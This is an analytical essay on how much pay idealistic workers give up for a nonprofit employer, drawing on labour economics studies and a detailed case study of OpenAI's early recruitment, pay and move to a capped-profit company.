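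Temple University's *Do Nonprofit CEOs Donate Labor* (2025) describes a more recent study of what happened to nonprofit chief executives when states raised the minimum wage. Many took pay cuts as their organisations' labour costs rose, and the cuts were larger among those the researchers expected to believe more firmly in the cause. This is some of the most direct evidence that well-paid people donate labour. However, a chief executive who cuts her own pay to protect an organisation she already runs is in a different position from an outsider deciding whether to join.

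Many people who work for nonprofits do not know it. In Florida, 72% of hospital workers were employed by nonprofits according to official records, but only 43% said so in a government survey. Johnston and Johnston estimate that, across industries, the number of people who got this wrong was at least half the number of nonprofit workers. Someone who does not know that an employer is a nonprofit cannot be giving up pay for that status. But Johnston and Johnston found no sign that the pay loss was smaller in industries where more people were mistaken, so ignorance does not explain the pattern in the table. Ignorance is also less of a problem for an employer like OpenAI, which put its nonprofit status at the centre of its launch announcement.

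### Mission without nonprofit status

Industry comparisons may remove most of the effect of mission, so Burbano's (2016) *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* is useful because it measures that effect separately, through experiments on two online job marketplaces. Burbano recruited people for short jobs, told a random selection of them about the employer's social responsibility, and recorded the pay each person would accept. In one experiment, those who received the information bid 44% less for the same job. In the other, the average effect was marginal, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded.

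The 44% is striking, but a freelancer who accepts less for one small job risks little, because she can go back to her usual rate the next day. Idealism may not be the main reason she accepts less, either. Columbia Business School, where Burbano works, explains that people trust socially responsible firms more and so expect better treatment from them. A worker who has never met her employer and worries about getting paid might reasonably accept a lower price for that reassurance. This resembles the argument about nonprofit status as a commitment, except that here a few sentences from the employer were enough.

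Another group of economists set up their own firm to hire real workers. Advertising the work as socially oriented increased the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% wage increase would have. It also attracted more productive workers, who did better work. Like the Body Shop in Besley and Ghatak's account of motivated workers, the firm benefited without becoming a nonprofit.

The closest evidence on research staff comes from young biologists finishing their postdoctoral training, many of whom receive several job offers at once. Some employers give scientists more freedom to take part in open science than others do. Comparing pay across different scientists can mislead, because firms that offer more freedom may attract the best researchers, who can earn high salaries anywhere. Comparing offers made to the same person avoids this problem, and in those comparisons the offers with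 more scientific freedom came with lower pay, even among jobs outside universities.

OpenAI also promised to encourage its researchers to publish, so its early staff may have accepted lower pay partly for scientific freedom. Several for-profit laboratories offered that freedom too. PhD students close to entering the job market differ widely in how much extra pay they would want in return for giving up the right to publish.

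None of these studies tests the effect of nonprofit status. They suggest that some people will give up a good deal of pay for mission and research freedom, so nonprofit status alone probably accounts for only part of what an idealistic recruit gives up.

### Whether high pay puts idealists off

Francois argued that high salaries may attract the wrong people to mission-driven employers. Field experiments in poorer countries have tested this, with mixed results.

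Erika Deserranno, in *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), studied recruitment for a new job as a community health promoter in Uganda. She varied what villagers heard about the likely earnings. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged people with strong social motives, who tended to stay longer and do the job better. Villagers who expected the job to pay well also thought it did less good for the community.

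*Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, studies a Mexican government programme that recruited staff to work in poor communities. The programme randomly offered 5,000 pesos a month at some recruitment sites and 3,750 at others. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, and they were no less interested in public service.

Differences between the two jobs could explain this. Ugandan villagers knew little about the health promoter's job, so they used the pay to guess what kind of job it was. In Mexico the employer was a government and the job came with an ordinary salary, so applicants may have learned little about the job's purpose from a somewhat larger salary. If so, high pay does the most damage when candidates are still unsure whether an employer is sincere about its mission.

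An employer can also be selective about whom it hires. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), by Nava Ashraf and colleagues, describes a national recruitment drive for health workers in Zambia that offered the same pay everywhere but advertised career prospects in some districts and community service in others. The career advertisements attracted less public-spirited applicants, but only among the less talented. The people hired through them were more able than those hired through the service advertisements and just as public-spirited, and their better work reduced child malnutrition by about 25%. A laboratory that rejects most of its applicants may be able to offer attractive careers without hiring less idealistic staff.

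### From ordinary salaries to million-dollar offers

Very few people in these studies had outside offers like those of a leading AI researcher. From 1998 to 2022, the public data from the survey behind the Department of Labor's figures recorded all weekly earnings above $2,885, roughly $150,000 a year, as exactly that amount. By 2022 about 10% of men and 5% of women had reached the limit, and the economists had to use a formula to estimate their average pay. In the raw data, salaries of $300,000 and $3 million look the same, so the pay someone gave up by choosing the lower one would not appear.

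Florida's earnings records are better in this respect, but Johnston and Johnston ranked people by their pay relative to others in the same industry, so the "high earners" in their study are not necessarily rich. The manager of a successful nursery could appear near the top. Their 10% estimate describes people who were doing well in their own field, which might mean earning $80,000 a year.

It is also unclear how these figures scale to higher pay. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a researcher with an offer of $500,000 would give up $50,000, or 10%, for an employer's nonprofit status. If her best offer rises to $2 million, she might still give up 10%, which is now $200,000, or she might still give up $50,000, which is now only 2.5%. She might also give up far more than 10%, because losing half of $2 million would change her life less than losing half of $60,000. The larger losses among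 Florida's better-paid workers are some evidence against a fixed sum, but they don't show how someone would behave at incomes so much higher.

Average pay gaps tend to hide one advantage of a small laboratory, which is that it needs only a few motivated workers. Jones (2015), in *The supply and demand of motivated labor*, argues that nonprofits can pay less only while there are enough motivated workers to fill their jobs. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 accountants in a city would take $10,000 less to work for a charity, and the rest want full pay. If charities need 30 accountants, they can pay all of them $10,000 less. If they need 200, they have to offer the market wage to attract the last 150, and will probably end up paying it to everyone. Jones found that the pay penalty was largest in places where nonprofits needed only a small share of the workforce.

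Element AI estimated that 22,000 people were qualified, so a laboratory that wanted 50 researchers needed fewer than one in 400 of them. It could look for the few who cared most about its mission or nonprofit status, even if the typical researcher would not have accepted lower pay for either. An average pay gap of 1% in Florida is therefore compatible with a handful of people taking very large pay cuts. This also suggests that the discount will shrink as a laboratory grows and has to hire people who care less.

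The studies also cover little about equity, which made up much of the pay at rival AI companies. A lawyer who chose public interest work in 1973 could look up roughly what a private firm would have paid, but a researcher who turns down shares in a young company cannot know how much she is giving up and may learn years later that it was far more than she thought.

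## How OpenAI recruited as a nonprofit, 2015 to 2018

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it had a handful of staff and no product, and it wanted researchers whom Google and Facebook would pay as much as several million dollars a year. Its founders discussed this problem by email, and many of the emails became public after one founder, Elon Musk, sued OpenAI (a judge dismissed his claims in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines these emails with others that OpenAI released itself. Both sides had reasons to choose emails that helped their case, and few of the emails come from researchers deciding whether to join. They are still good evidence of what the founders offered researchers and what they expected would attract them.

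### Shares in other people's start-ups

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested the lab to Musk in May 2015. He thought many of the top 50 or so people in the field might join. He proposed some sort of nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world, with "startup-like compensation if it works" for the people working on it. Those aims are hard to combine because a nonprofit has no shares to give its staff. A month later, Altman suggested paying competitive salaries and adding shares from Y Combinator. He thought this would remove some of the conflict, because researchers could make a lot of money, but not from what they built.

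This plan avoids the nonprofit's main disadvantage in hiring and keeps most of what makes it trustworthy, since researchers who own shares in unrelated start-ups have little reason to push their own lab towards profit. Musk was not convinced, and wrote in November that combining Y Combinator stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives" and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

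The founders made the nonprofit form a large part of their pitch to researchers, though they do not seem to have chosen it mainly to attract staff. Altman's stated reason was that the technology should belong to everyone, and he and Musk were still discussing the structure three weeks before the launch.

### An announcement written for recruits

Greg Brockman, who handled much of the early hiring, sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement on 22 November. He thought it most important to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group. Musk suggested a short version for the public with a link to a longer one for recruiting. He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending".

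Three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a new opening for the announcement. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote, adding that he was not sure Brockman totally understood this. In the draft, Musk admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", but praised the goal and the structure and said he hoped these mattered most to the best people. Altman rewrote the middle and kept those lines. The published announcement contains a warning about difficult work instead of low pay.

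An employer loses little by admitting that pay is low, since candidates will see the offer letter anyway, and the admission may put off people who mainly want money. Francois had described the same kind of selection among public servants. Musk's draft also mentions the structure separately from the goal, which is the clearest sign that the founders expected the legal form itself to persuade people, though it is harder to tell whether it did.

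### DeepMind's counteroffers

On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's London AI lab, would make "massive counteroffers" to all of OpenAI's recruits the next day. He told Musk that DeepMind was already cornering people at NIPS, a leading AI conference, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He believed the mission motivated all of them, but that a raise would show them OpenAI would look after them. About an hour later he reported that everyone felt great and people were joking that DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon, Musk wrote in an email to the team that OpenAI was badly outgunned, "but we have right on our side and that counts for a lot".

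The founders used pay as well as the moral appeal. The day after the launch, they raised each founding team member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. Brockman later wrote that they also told the team OpenAI was financially committed to them as it became successful, and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

The raise addressed researchers' worries about their future pay. A nonprofit's ban on paying out profits does little to settle those worries, especially when the lab has no surplus to share, though it gives researchers some assurance about what the lab will do with their work.

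The order of events may also have helped. Higher pay can attract people who care less about the mission, as Deserranno found in Uganda, but these researchers had already agreed to join for $175,000. OpenAI could therefore pay them more without changing the kind of person it attracted. There is no sign in Altman's emails that he planned this, and he seems to have been reacting to DeepMind.

### What the first researchers gave up

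In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a summary of OpenAI's pay offers, along with what several researchers could earn elsewhere. Members of the founding team had a salary of $275,000 plus 0.25% of Y Combinator stock. Wojciech Zaremba, who was finishing a PhD when he joined OpenAI, had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was then interviewing, was making $765,000 a year at Google, including $600,000 in stock. DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000.

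Counting only salary, Zaremba gave up $975,000 a year, or 78% of the Facebook offer. Under the founding team's terms, Goodfellow would give up 64% and Schulman nothing.

The Y Combinator stock narrows these gaps. Brockman valued 0.12% of it at $125,000. Nobody could expect to sell the shares for eight years, so he discounted their eventual value by 20% a year, which reduces $750,000 to about $126,000. By the same valuation, the founding team's 0.25% was worth about $260,000.

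Brockman did not make clear whether the team received this stock once or every year. The email template he had been sending with offers in November suggests a repeated grant, because it promised 0.25% of each batch of Y Combinator start-ups the researcher was present for. The table shows both possibilities and, if the grant was made only once, spreads it over four years.

| Researcher | Pay elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's salary alone ($275,000) | With one stock grant ($340,000 a year) | With a yearly stock grant ($535,000 a year) |
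|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaremba | $1,250,000 (Facebook) | 78% less | 73% less | 57% less |
| Goodfellow | $765,000 (Google) | 64% less | 56% less | 30% less |
| Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind) | 10% more | 36% more | 114% more |

A candidate who expected Y Combinator's start-ups to succeed and was willing to wait eight years might have seen no sacrifice. Brockman's figures imply that 0.25% of Y Combinator would eventually be worth over $1.5 million, which would make a yearly grant worth more than Zaremba's whole offer from Facebook.

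The calculation also uses the salary after the raise. When Zaremba and Schulman agreed to join, OpenAI was offering $175,000, which was 86% less than Facebook's offer to Zaremba and 30% less than DeepMind's to Schulman. Unless they expected a raise, these percentages are a better measure of the cash they were willing to give up. Schulman also thought he could easily negotiate DeepMind's offer up to $300,000.

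Zaremba's figure probably exaggerates what he would normally have earned. *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, a *Wired* article from April 2016, quotes him calling the money he was offered as OpenAI was coming together "borderline crazy". He said it was two or three times his market value, and OpenAI did not match it. If he meant the $1.25 million, his usual market value was between about $420,000 and $625,000, and OpenAI's raised salary was 34% to 56% below that. Facebook may have offered more than his market value only because it was about to lose him. As of February, Brockman knew of no written offer.

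Andrew Tulloch, who was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting an offer from OpenAI but worried about the pay cut. New recruits got $175,000 plus a target bonus of $125,000, about 63% less than he was making. Brockman was unsure how firmly to hold to this standard offer. He asked whether to tell Tulloch to join only if he was excited enough to accept the cut, and to point out that others had left more behind. This would have made the pay cut a test of commitment. Musk replied, "Let's go higher," because he thought OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or lose to DeepMind.

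OpenAI paid interns $9,000 a month when Google paid about $11,000, and Brockman thought this might have lost them an undecided candidate, though the difference was much smaller than what the founding team gave up. People differed in how much they would sacrifice, so the founding team is a poor guide to what the next hundred recruits would accept.

### What OpenAI actually paid

Goodfellow did join, but the tax filing for 2016 suggests that he gave up little or nothing in his first year. Siviq, a website that publishes nonprofits' filings, lists a salary of $208,243 and a bonus of $600,000. The salary is about what someone on the founding team's $275,000 a year would earn between late March and December, and the bonus equals a year of his Google stock. OpenAI therefore seems to have paid him at the founding team's rate and replaced his stock with cash. He returned to Google after 11 months,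 according to Metz.

Ilya Sutskever is the strongest example of someone who turned down money. He testified in May 2026 that he had declined $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). ABC7 calls this a salary, but WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* describes it as an annual compensation offer, which could include stock. OpenAI paid him $1.9 million in 2016, made up of a $900,000 salary and a $1 million bonus. That was 68% less than Google's offer but almost seven times the founding team's standard salary.

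Sutskever gave up more in the next two years, when OpenAI paid him $748,908 (2017) and $175,000 (2018), according to the filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Over the three years he received about $2.8 million, whereas Google's offer would have paid $18 million if it had stayed the same. He recalled the $6 million figure more than ten years after the offer, but in 2018 he had already told Metz that he and others had turned down offers worth several times what they accepted.

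Other researchers' pay rose. Schulman earned $275,000 in 2016, $718,728 in 2017 and $541,667 in 2018. His 2017 pay was almost three times what DeepMind had offered him. Zaremba earned $508,584 in 2017, which reduced the gap with Facebook's old offer from 78% to 59%. Five OpenAI researchers made more than $500,000 that year. By Metz's figures, this was above the usual range for specialists with little industry experience, but below what the most famous researchers could get.

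Some researchers accepted large pay cuts to join OpenAI, but it soon reduced several of those cuts and spent heavily on a few stars, so its early researchers were not simply idealists working for low pay. Sutskever and Goodfellow together received 39% of OpenAI's spending on pay and benefits in 2016, when it employed 52 people. The filing reports no equity-based pay for the people it names. The November template described the Y Combinator stock as payment for advising Y Combinator, which might explain why the stock does not appear in the filing.

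### Openness as a recruiting strategy

In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI went further than its launch promise on publishing. It said that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment" and would make its research freely available, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

On 2 January 2016, within a month of the launch, Sutskever told the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He was replying to an email Musk had forwarded to them, which argued that open-source AI could be dangerous. Sutskever explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium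 term for recruitment purposes".

A candidate who valued openness for its own sake would have wanted to know this, and the founders did share part of it. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact checker acknowledging that giving away research might not always be best, for example if a technology was dangerous. But he did not mention that openness helped with hiring, and a researcher could easily have assumed that OpenAI would publish freely unless safety prevented it.

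By January 2018, Brockman was telling Musk that "we don't encourage paper writing", so counting OpenAI's papers was a poor way to judge it. In the charter it prepared that spring, OpenAI still promised to publish most of its research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce publication over time.

Nonprofit status did not protect researchers' ability to publish, because a nonprofit can keep its research secret without distributing profits. Researchers who joined because they expected to publish were relying on the founders' intentions, just as they would have at Google or Facebook.

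### "Our biggest tool"

In the same email of January 2018, Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". The copy published by OpenAI (2024) includes his list of what the lab had to do to keep it:

- Try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty should be to humanity.
- Put more effort into safety, and not treat it as a fig leaf.
- Give governments policy advice that they could trust.
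- Be seen as a public good for the research community, and keep other organisations honest by example.

Brockman listed remaining a nonprofit first, but he proposed only to "try our best" to do so. He did not say in the list that the moral high ground was for hiring, and it would also have helped with donors and governments. He was writing to OpenAI's largest donor, who had told him that day that the lab was on a path to certain failure, so he had good reason to emphasise its principles.

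Elsewhere in the email, Brockman wrote that "we lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." If he was right, few candidates doubted the mission or the structure, but some still would not accept the pay. He hoped to improve hiring by recruiting personally, as he had in the early days.

His growth plans would have made this harder. OpenAI had about 40 people at the start of 2017, and he wanted 300 by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020. By Jones's argument, a lab that size could not fill all its jobs with people willing to work for less.

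Musk had used the same phrase four months earlier, during talks about turning OpenAI into a company. According to call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, he wanted to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground" while moving to a new structure. He apparently thought OpenAI could keep its good reputation without its nonprofit status. If candidates agreed, the status had little recruiting value of its own.

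### Other reasons to join

OpenAI had several attractions that a company could also have offered. One was its founders' fame, which they used to recruit. Altman told Musk in June 2015 that even his public support would probably help with hiring, and before the launch Musk offered to phone anyone who seemed uncertain. Musk worked especially hard to recruit Sutskever. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports his claim that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. Mollman (2023) describes the contest as a big reason Musk and Page are no longer friends.

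Brockman needed less persuading, and was interested before he knew what legal form the lab would take. In *My path to OpenAI*, he recalls that as he was preparing to leave the payments company Stripe, he told Altman that working on AI was his life goal. Altman replied that he had been thinking about starting an AI lab through Y Combinator.

The $1 billion pledge probably also helped, because it suggested that OpenAI could afford computers and would still exist in a few years. The money arrived slowly, with donations from 2016 to 2018 totaling about $97 million. Musk gave roughly $38 million in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. More than a quarter of the first year's donations seems to have been a loan from Altman that he turned into a gift, since the filing lists a $3.75 million loan from him and a non-cash donation equal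 to that sum plus interest. Candidates in 2015 could not have known any of this, so the pledge may have persuaded them anyway.

Sutskever's presence mattered enough that Musk asked about it first when he heard of DeepMind's counteroffers. If other researchers accepted lower salaries to work with him, his $1.9 million was partly a recruiting cost, and OpenAI recovered some of it by paying them less. A for-profit start-up could also have hired him to attract other researchers for less pay.

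Freedom to publish is a weaker explanation because OpenAI's rivals offered it too. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk that Google had submitted 83 papers to one leading AI conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Freedom from commercial pressure was more distinctive. The *Wired* article reports that OpenAI offered researchers the chance to work on the future instead of "products and quarterly earnings". A company could make the same promise, but its shareholders might later object.

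Brockman wrote in his email on pay that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, probably with stock on top, but he did not think anyone good was accepting. If he was right, good researchers were already turning down high pay at places they found unattractive, and OpenAI's apparent ability to hire for less may partly reflect their low opinion of the alternatives.

Some recruits may also have expected their sacrifice to be temporary. Altman had wanted "startup-like compensation" from the beginning, and the founders asked the team to trust that OpenAI would take care of them later. In August 2017, while the founders were discussing how to divide shares in a possible company, Brockman noted that Sutskever had in some ways contributed millions by giving up his earning potential at Google. Brockman was treating the lost pay as something like an investment. By May 2026, Sutskever's stake in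 OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. He could not have counted on that in 2015, when OpenAI had no shares, but even a small chance of a large reward makes a pay cut easier to accept.

There is less direct evidence that nonprofit status itself attracted people. An early OpenAI researcher, in an interview republished in the Future of Life Institute's *Inside OpenAI*, worried about a few for-profit companies monopolizing powerful AI. Someone with that fear would have a reason to prefer a lab without shareholders. OpenAI also says that its team did not want to work at Tesla when Musk proposed merging the two in early 2018, although the merger would have brought an immediate $1 billion budget. The team seems to have preferred the nonprofit to a company with more money, but it also had other reasons to object, since Tesla made cars and Musk ran it. OpenAI gave this account while defending itself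 against Musk's lawsuit.

Some who left went to for-profit companies. Besides Goodfellow and Karpathy, Metz mentions Pieter Abbeel and two others, who started a robotics company. OpenAI's nonprofit status was not enough to keep them, whatever their reasons for joining.

Nonprofit status probably accounted for only a small part of these pay cuts, and it may not have saved OpenAI any money on Schulman and Goodfellow. But if it accounted for even a tenth of the $975,000 that Zaremba gave up, it was worth nearly $100,000 a year, about as much as the raise OpenAI gave the founding team to hold off DeepMind.

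Even a large discount on salaries matters less to an organisation that spends most of its money on other things. Salaries were 59% of OpenAI's spending in 2016 but only 26% in 2018. If its staff worked for a third less than they could have earned elsewhere in both years, OpenAI saved about $3.3 million in 2016, equal to 30% of its total spending, and $6.6 million in 2018, equal to 13%.

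## Why commercial funding weakens the appeal of nonprofit status

By 2018, OpenAI was spending nearly three times as much on other things as on its staff. Karen Hao, a journalist who profiled the lab for *MIT Technology Review* and later wrote *Empire of AI*, thinks this kind of shift in spending explains why it moved away from nonprofit status. In StationLM's interview transcript *We All Suffer from OpenAI’s Pursuit of Scale w/ Karen Hao* (2026), she argues that Altman has repeatedly identified whatever was holding OpenAI back and found a way round it.

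OpenAI's bottleneck was talent at first. Google employed most of the best researchers and OpenAI could not match its salaries, so it offered them a higher purpose. Hao reports that Altman asked Sutskever whether he wanted to do more than build products for a for-profit company. Others then came to learn from Sutskever. About a year and a half after the launch, OpenAI's leaders decided they had to build far larger supercomputers to stay ahead, and the bottleneck became capital. In Hao's account, it was then "easy to shed" what had attracted the talent.

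Hao goes further in Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), where she says that Altman chose the nonprofit form because he could not compete on capital and needed another way to attract researchers and public goodwill. The emails from 2015 support only part of this. Altman was certainly thinking about recruitment, but the reason he gave Musk for the nonprofit was that the technology should belong to the world. (He was also trying to win Musk over, so this may not have been his only reason.)

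### The founders' doubts in 2017

Hao's timing fits the messages from 2017 that OpenAI has published. On 12 July, nineteen months after the launch, Sutskever told Musk that the lab should go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that they would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build artificial general intelligence. The next day, Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Within ten days, Brockman had written a timetable that called for a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and a for-profit company from 2018.

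The talks that followed broke down over who would control the company. Musk wanted majority ownership and the job of chief executive, and in September he had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose. Sutskever and Brockman refused his terms in an email because they feared he would end up with sole control of a very powerful technology. They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, which was why they had not objected sooner. Sutskever had turned down millions of dollars a year to join a nonprofit, yet the prospect of shares affected his judgment before anyone had received any.

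Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. A researcher who had accepted a low salary could also have complained of subsidizing a start-up.

In his private notes from November, which OpenAI published after Musk's lawyers quoted from them, Brockman wrote "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a company with a public purpose. He also wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI says the two were being scrupulous by refusing to accept terms from Musk that they might not keep. They did rank a well-funded nonprofit as their second choice. But even if OpenAI's explanation is right, two of the lab's most important people did not think of its legal form as permanent.

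The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI did not settle whether OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI argued that nobody had made that promise, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, and Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that it did not rule on the merits. Musk testified that he would have accepted a small for-profit subsidiary "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog", as Quartz (2026) reports. He told the court that he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company, which he called "having your cake and eating it too", but not to for-profit AI companies as such, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. For hiring, whether candidates thought OpenAI had made a binding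 promise matters more than whether it had.

### Was talent still the bottleneck?

The 2017 messages fit less well with Hao's idea that capital replaced talent as the problem. In the email that asked for 5,000 processors, Sutskever also wrote that OpenAI was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", and he wanted to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020. Brockman noted in November that more money would not make the lab move faster at that moment. Two months later, he told Musk that OpenAI was losing candidates over pay. It seems that OpenAI needed both capital and talent, and that money had become a better way to recruit the next hundred researchers than nonprofit status was.

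Giving up nonprofit status was not especially easy either. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with the lab, told him that Holden Karnofsky, later listed as a director of OpenAI, was annoyed by the move towards a for-profit and might offer more money if it stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. In January 2018 the founders considered selling a digital currency to raise $10 billion. Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had a lot of concerns, and said it was really important to get the staff's agreement. Musk soon decided that everyone involved in the sale would lose their credibility, and by then the others no longer liked the idea either. OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until March 2019, and it took another six and a half years to issue ordinary shares.

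Donations were far too small for what the founders wanted to do. OpenAI (2024) reports total cash donations of $137 million, plus discounted computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and says that in 2019 it expected to need about $10 billion, roughly 73 times the cash donated. In early 2018, Brockman found that the people he approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing, which suggests that many of them would fund the mission only if they might get their money back.

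OpenAI has an interest in presenting the change as unavoidable. The $10 billion was the cost of one strategy, building the most advanced AI itself before Google did. Hao thinks OpenAI chose to pursue scale and could have done useful research without it. If she is right, a smaller lab could have stayed a nonprofit, though it might have lost the researchers who most wanted to work on the most advanced AI.

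### The capped-profit company as a job offer

In March 2019, OpenAI said its profit-making arm, OpenAI LP, would help it raise investment and "attract employees with startup-like equity". It also listed "attracting and retaining talented people" among the things that would cost billions, along with cloud computing and supercomputers.

Staff and investors would own stakes in the new company, each with a limit on what it could pay out. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $1 million could receive up to $100 million, and if the stake would otherwise have paid $150 million, the other $50 million would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower multiples for later investors. It said it would agree on each limit in advance with the person concerned, but did not publish a figure for staff.

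A cap this high does little to hurt an employer's recruitment. A researcher who hopes her stake will be worth $2 million has no reason to turn down a job because the stake can never be worth more than $200 million. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors would have needed to make more than $10 billion in total before the nonprofit received any excess from their stakes.

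For the same reason, the cap gave little protection in the early years. If OpenAI could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a product too soon, investors and staff who had already reached their caps would have no financial reason to want the release, because the money would go to the nonprofit. Those far below their caps would gain from it much as shareholders of an ordinary company would. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the nonprofit form reduces the temptation from the first dollar of profit, whereas a cap has no effect until people have already made a lot of money.

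Part of Altman's original plan was to give researchers shares in other people's start-ups. From 2019, the new equity instead tied their wealth to the success of their own lab.

OpenAI added other safeguards to preserve the promise it had made as a nonprofit:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first duty was to OpenAI's charter.
- Every investor and employee signed an agreement, with a large purple box at the top, accepting that this duty came before some or all of their financial stake.
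- Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at any one time. On the eight-person board of 2019, that meant three at most.
- Directors with stakes could not vote where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission, including on payouts.

Altman later told Musk that the board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it. On paper, these protections are much stronger than a mission statement. A candidate who trusted the directors might reasonably have thought that OpenAI LP was nearly as good as the nonprofit, and it came with shares.

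The people who made the arrangement could also change it. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". Irpan reported that critics feared the cap of 100 times could become 1,000, and the number had apparently already changed once. A year before the announcement, Zilis told Musk that Altman was considering a cap of 50 times for a handful of large corporate investors. The two caps may have been meant for different people, but neither seems to have been based on a principle that would have made it hard to change.

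### Why competition can remove the nonprofit discount

Ghatak and Mueller give a more general reason to expect the nonprofit's advantage to disappear. In their model, the advantage can disappear even if workers remain just as idealistic and nobody breaks a promise.

The model starts with the research project described earlier, in which an assistant works for less at a nonprofit because she knows that the head of the laboratory would not step in to save the project if she slacked. The cost of her effort is set at 1, A is the wage that would make an uninterested worker afraid of losing the job, and v is the value that a motivated worker puts on the project's success. In the simplest version, a company has to pay the motivated worker A − v, while a nonprofit has to pay only A(1 − v), so the nonprofit saves (A − 1)v.

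The head of the laboratory pays for this saving by giving up some of the project's earnings, so that a rescue is no longer worth his while. If the project earns π, he values its success at m and a rescue would cost him c, he must give up π + m − c. He prefers the nonprofit form when

(A − 1)v > π + m − c.

As an invented example, suppose the assistant's effort costs her $50,000 and A is 2, so an uninterested worker earns $100,000. The motivated assistant values success at $25,000, so a company has to pay her $75,000 and a nonprofit $50,000. The project earns $100,000, the head values its success at $40,000, and a rescue would cost him $120,000, so he has to give up $20,000 of the earnings. Nonprofit status saves him $25,000 in wages, which leaves him $5,000 better off.

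The assistant would rather work for the company because the project succeeds either way and the company pays her $25,000 more. Whether she has to accept the nonprofit's wage depends on how many people like her there are.

If ten laboratories are hiring and fifteen motivated assistants want to work, five assistants will be left out. An assistant who refuses $50,000 may end up without a job, so the laboratories can be nonprofits or companies, whichever suits them. If there are only six motivated assistants, four laboratories have to hire uninterested workers at $100,000. These four will all be companies, because nonprofit status does not make uninterested workers any cheaper. A motivated assistant earning $50,000 at a nonprofit can then offer to work for one of these companies for $99,000, and the company saves $1,000 by hiring her. Such offers continue until every motivated assistant earns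 about $100,000. At that wage, the head of a nonprofit still gives up $20,000 of earnings but saves nothing on wages, so he would do better running the laboratory as a company.

Higher profits have a similar effect even when motivated workers are plentiful. If the project earned $110,000, the head would have to give up $30,000 to save $25,000, so he would choose a company from the start. Ghatak and Mueller note that about 330 of some 5,000 American nonprofit hospitals converted to for-profit status between 1970 and 1995, mainly for financial reasons. But in their model, nonprofits can survive however scarce motivated workers are if no company would find the work worth doing.

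The model implies that nonprofits should do well when jobs are scarce. American nonprofits increased their paid and volunteer workforces by more than 5% between 2002 and 2004, while total employment fell slightly. The pay evidence fits the model less well. If a weak job market allows nonprofits to underpay idealists, their pay should fall furthest behind in a recession, but in Florida the gap was largest in the boom year of 2005 and reversed after the financial crisis.

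### Do AI researchers fit the model?

Motivated AI researchers were scarce. DeepMind was trying to outbid OpenAI before OpenAI had launched. OpenAI's lawyer suggested at trial that Musk was trying to hire researchers away from the lab in 2017 while he sat on its board, and Musk did help recruit Karpathy to Tesla. Ghatak and Mueller expect nonprofits to be most common where workers are highly motivated but not very specialised. AI researchers may be as idealistic as aid workers, but very few people can do AI research.

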